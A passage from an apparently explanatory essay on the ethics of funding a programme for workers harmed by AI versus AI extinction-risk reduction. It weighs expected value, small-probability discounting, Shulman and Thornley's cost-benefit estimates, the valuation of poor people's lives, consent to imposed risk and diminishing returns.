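| 0.00001 | 820 | 33,000 | 2 minutes | 10 million |

If only present people count, the programmes break even at a cut of about 0.003 points. Someone who thinks the estimate for B has a 50 percent chance of being right, and that B would otherwise achieve nothing, should treat the cut as 0.005 points and still choose B. If the chance is below about 30 percent, they should choose A. Throughout the table, strict one-by-one views favour A, and longtermism with the 100 trillion figure favours B.

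B could also backfire, for example if safety research made AI more useful and companies developed it faster. If B had a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, it would lower the risk by only 0.002 points on average, and A would be the better choice. But A's benefits are uncertain too, because there is little evidence so far about AI's effects on wages. If A had only a 50 percent chance of working, B would need to lower the risk by only 0.0015 points to match it.

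Some philosophers would go further and ignore very small probabilities. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates the problem they want to avoid. A charity with a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people saves ten lives on average, as does one with a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000. Donors who go by this average would pass up certain rescues for a charity that will almost surely save no one, as long as the number it might save is large enough.

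Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* supports this by arguing that the evidence about very improbable outcomes is usually too coarse to justify a definite probability. For example, the evidence can't distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, though expected welfare could differ a thousandfold between them.

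Any cut-off is hard to justify. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. B's effect is exactly at that threshold. If B were split into 100 smaller grants, each would fall below it, even though together they would achieve the same thing. The same rule would mean ignoring every ticket's chance of winning a million-ticket lottery, even though one of them will win.

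If the risk of extinction from AI is 5 percent, extinction is not improbable, even though B changes that risk very little. The case for rounding small probabilities down to zero is therefore stronger against a speculative project with a one in a trillion chance of mattering than against a large government programme aimed at a risk that many experts take seriously. Weak evidence is a good reason to lower an estimate, but lowering it to zero requires confidence that the danger is absent or that nothing can be done about it.

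### The case that leaves out future people

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify large spending to prevent catastrophes without appealing to longtermism. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, they calculate a risk of about 17 percent over the next century. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

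Shulman and Thornley propose a set of American precautions costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and judge that these would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would prevent at least 181,500 American deaths on average. Valuing each death prevented at $7 million, the lowest figure the US transport department uses, they put the benefit at $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end, leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

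The weakest step is the estimate that risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement with little direct evidence behind it. If that reduction has a discounted value of $646 billion, the whole set of measures would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. AI accounts for only a small part of the cost, as Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same method, that spending would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 points, or one in 65,000.

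Someone who distrusts every forecast about AI could still support most of the package. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the pandemic measures are worthwhile even if they only help prevent another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending $32 billion a year.

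Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". In principle, it could lead a government to raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions and medical care to achieve tiny reductions in extinction risk. Low-paid people would find those costs hard to bear, and voters would probably reject such policies. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, but only up to a limit.

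Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't establish that one policy should come before another. Reducing present harms and preventing possible catastrophes might both be worth more than they cost, in which case a government that could afford both should fund both.

### Valuing the lives of rich and poor people

Cost-benefit analysis usually values safety by what people would pay for it, and poor people can pay less. Suppose a project lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for a million people, saving 100 lives on average. People in the United States would pay about $930 each for this, so the benefit is valued at $930 million. People in a country with one fiftieth of American income would pay about $19 each, so the benefit is valued at $19 million. If the project cost $50 million, its measured benefit would exceed its cost in the first country but not in the second, although it would save the same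 number of lives in both.

This practice caused an international dispute in the 1990s, when economists working on a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in poor countries at a small fraction of deaths in rich ones. Critics objected that rich countries had produced most of the emissions. The same complaint would apply to a study of an AI catastrophe that valued a death in Malawi at a fiftieth of a death in California, since nobody in Malawi built the systems.

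Similarly, without adjustment, a $3,000 wage loss counts the same for a warehouse worker as for a banker, although it hurts the worker far more. Willingness to pay can therefore undervalue both programmes' benefits to poor people.

One remedy is to give extra weight to money that goes to people with low incomes. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, a dollar is worth 50 times as much to someone with one fiftieth of the income. Multiplying the $19 by 50 gives about $950, so the two groups' lives count almost equally. In its guide to assessing public spending, Britain's Treasury lets officials use such weights.

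Another remedy is to apply one average figure to everyone, as American agencies generally do within the United States. This treats lives equally but can still hurt poor people if they have to pay. Suppose a safety rule is worth $930 to the average person and adds $500 a year to everyone's bills. A poor worker who would have paid only $350 for the extra safety is worse off under the rule. If richer taxpayers cover the cost, the worker gains.

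The comparison of A and B used years of life instead of money, so a Kenyan's year and a Canadian's year count equally. This measure has a different bias, because preventing a 75-year-old's death counts for much less than preventing a child's.

### Risks that people never agreed to

An asteroid and an AI system could pose the same risk of extinction, but companies choose to build the AI system. If a factory stores explosives beside a housing estate, its owner can't justify the danger just by showing that the factory's profits exceed the expected harm. The residents can reasonably object that they never agreed to the risk and don't share the profits.

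A rule against imposing any risk on people without their consent would be too strict, since it would forbid driving. People usually defend driving on the grounds that nearly everyone benefits from roads, including those endangered by other people's cars. This defence is weaker for AI if most of the profits go to a few companies while people everywhere face the danger. A farmer in Malawi might gain from better medicine, but has no say over how much risk a laboratory in San Francisco takes.

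Contractualists who follow Scanlon disagree about how to judge such risks. Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma. If people can object to a policy because of how it actually turns out, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because almost any policy harms someone. But if only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

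Compensation can help justify a risky activity, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that theories based only on people's prospects can't explain why eventual victims should receive it. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so any compensation would have to come beforehand, for example as a share of AI profits.

Voting might substitute for individual consent. Lazar and colleagues ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building "god-like" AI. But a majority in the United States can't consent on behalf of Kenyans. A worldwide veto could also harm sick people by delaying treatments that AI might help discover. Many people think imposing a risk of death is worse than failing to provide a benefit, though a patient with no other hope might disagree.

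Arguments about consent and responsibility support addressing present harms as well as preventing catastrophes. Workers rarely agreed to the software that cuts their hours or pay, and many can't afford to leave their jobs. If companies create both problems, the case for making them pay applies to both. Taking money for catastrophe prevention from a fund for laid-off workers would make people who did not create the risk pay to reduce it.

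### Where should the next dollar go?

Even someone who thinks extinction is the more important problem should not necessarily spend the next dollar on preventing it, because additional money usually achieves less as the best projects are funded. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the standard case for longtermism concerns the value of extra resources now, in a small number of decisions.

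Suppose a government can buy ten instalments in total, each costing as much as A or B. Every instalment of A saves 10 million years of life. The first instalment of B saves 33 million, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on:

33, 16, 11, 8, 7 …

The government should buy three instalments of B and then seven of A, spending 70 percent of the budget on workers even under the view that favoured B in the original choice. The split would be different if B's returns fell more slowly or A's also fell. Funding for AI safety is growing so fast that estimates of what an extra dollar achieves there may already be out of date.

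Lazar and colleagues stress that people can reduce present harms now. That is a good reason to act on wage theft today, but it is a reason to delay work on preventing extinction only if that work can wait. If dangerous systems might arrive within a few years, rules and safety tests that take years to develop are urgent too. If the danger is decades away, later researchers may know much more about which precautions work.

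Extinction would also be permanent, while people can at least partly repair some present harms. A government can repay stolen wages, for example, though money won't fully make up for an eviction or a child's lost schooling. The permanence of extinction gives some extra reason to preserve options, such as the ability to shut down a system, even when the estimated risk is low.

### Policies that serve both aims

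Jecker and colleagues suggest that the most promising policies reduce several large risks at once. They recommend preparing for a crisis as well as trying to prevent it. Lazar and colleagues similarly call for institutions that reduce existing harms and help society deal with new ones.

An inspectorate with the power to examine AI systems could address both present harms and possible catastrophes. Its staff might check whether a scheduling program breaks labour law, and use the same legal powers to demand safety records from a company training a much more capable model. The second job would require different technical skills, so the two would overlap only partly. The whistleblower protection the AFL-CIO wants could also help with both.

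Support for people who lose work could address both present harms and possible catastrophes, if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment. A legal right to a share of AI profits would protect people better than a payment that the government could withdraw. Pandemic precautions such as better protective equipment would help nurses and shop workers in an ordinary outbreak, and everyone in an engineered one.

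A joint policy still has to do better than splitting the money between A and B. If benefits scaled in proportion to spending, half of A and half of B would save about 21 million years of life. For the same total cost, an inspectorate that achieved 40 percent of each programme's benefits would save only 17 million. If it achieved 60 percent of each, it would save about 26 million and be better than the split for both workers and everyone at risk of extinction.

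Some policies help with one problem and worsen the other. A halt to building data centres might slow the development of dangerous systems, but electricians and builders would lose their jobs. Paying those workers while they looked for other jobs would make the policy more expensive. Without that payment, they would bear much of the cost of a precaution that protects everyone.
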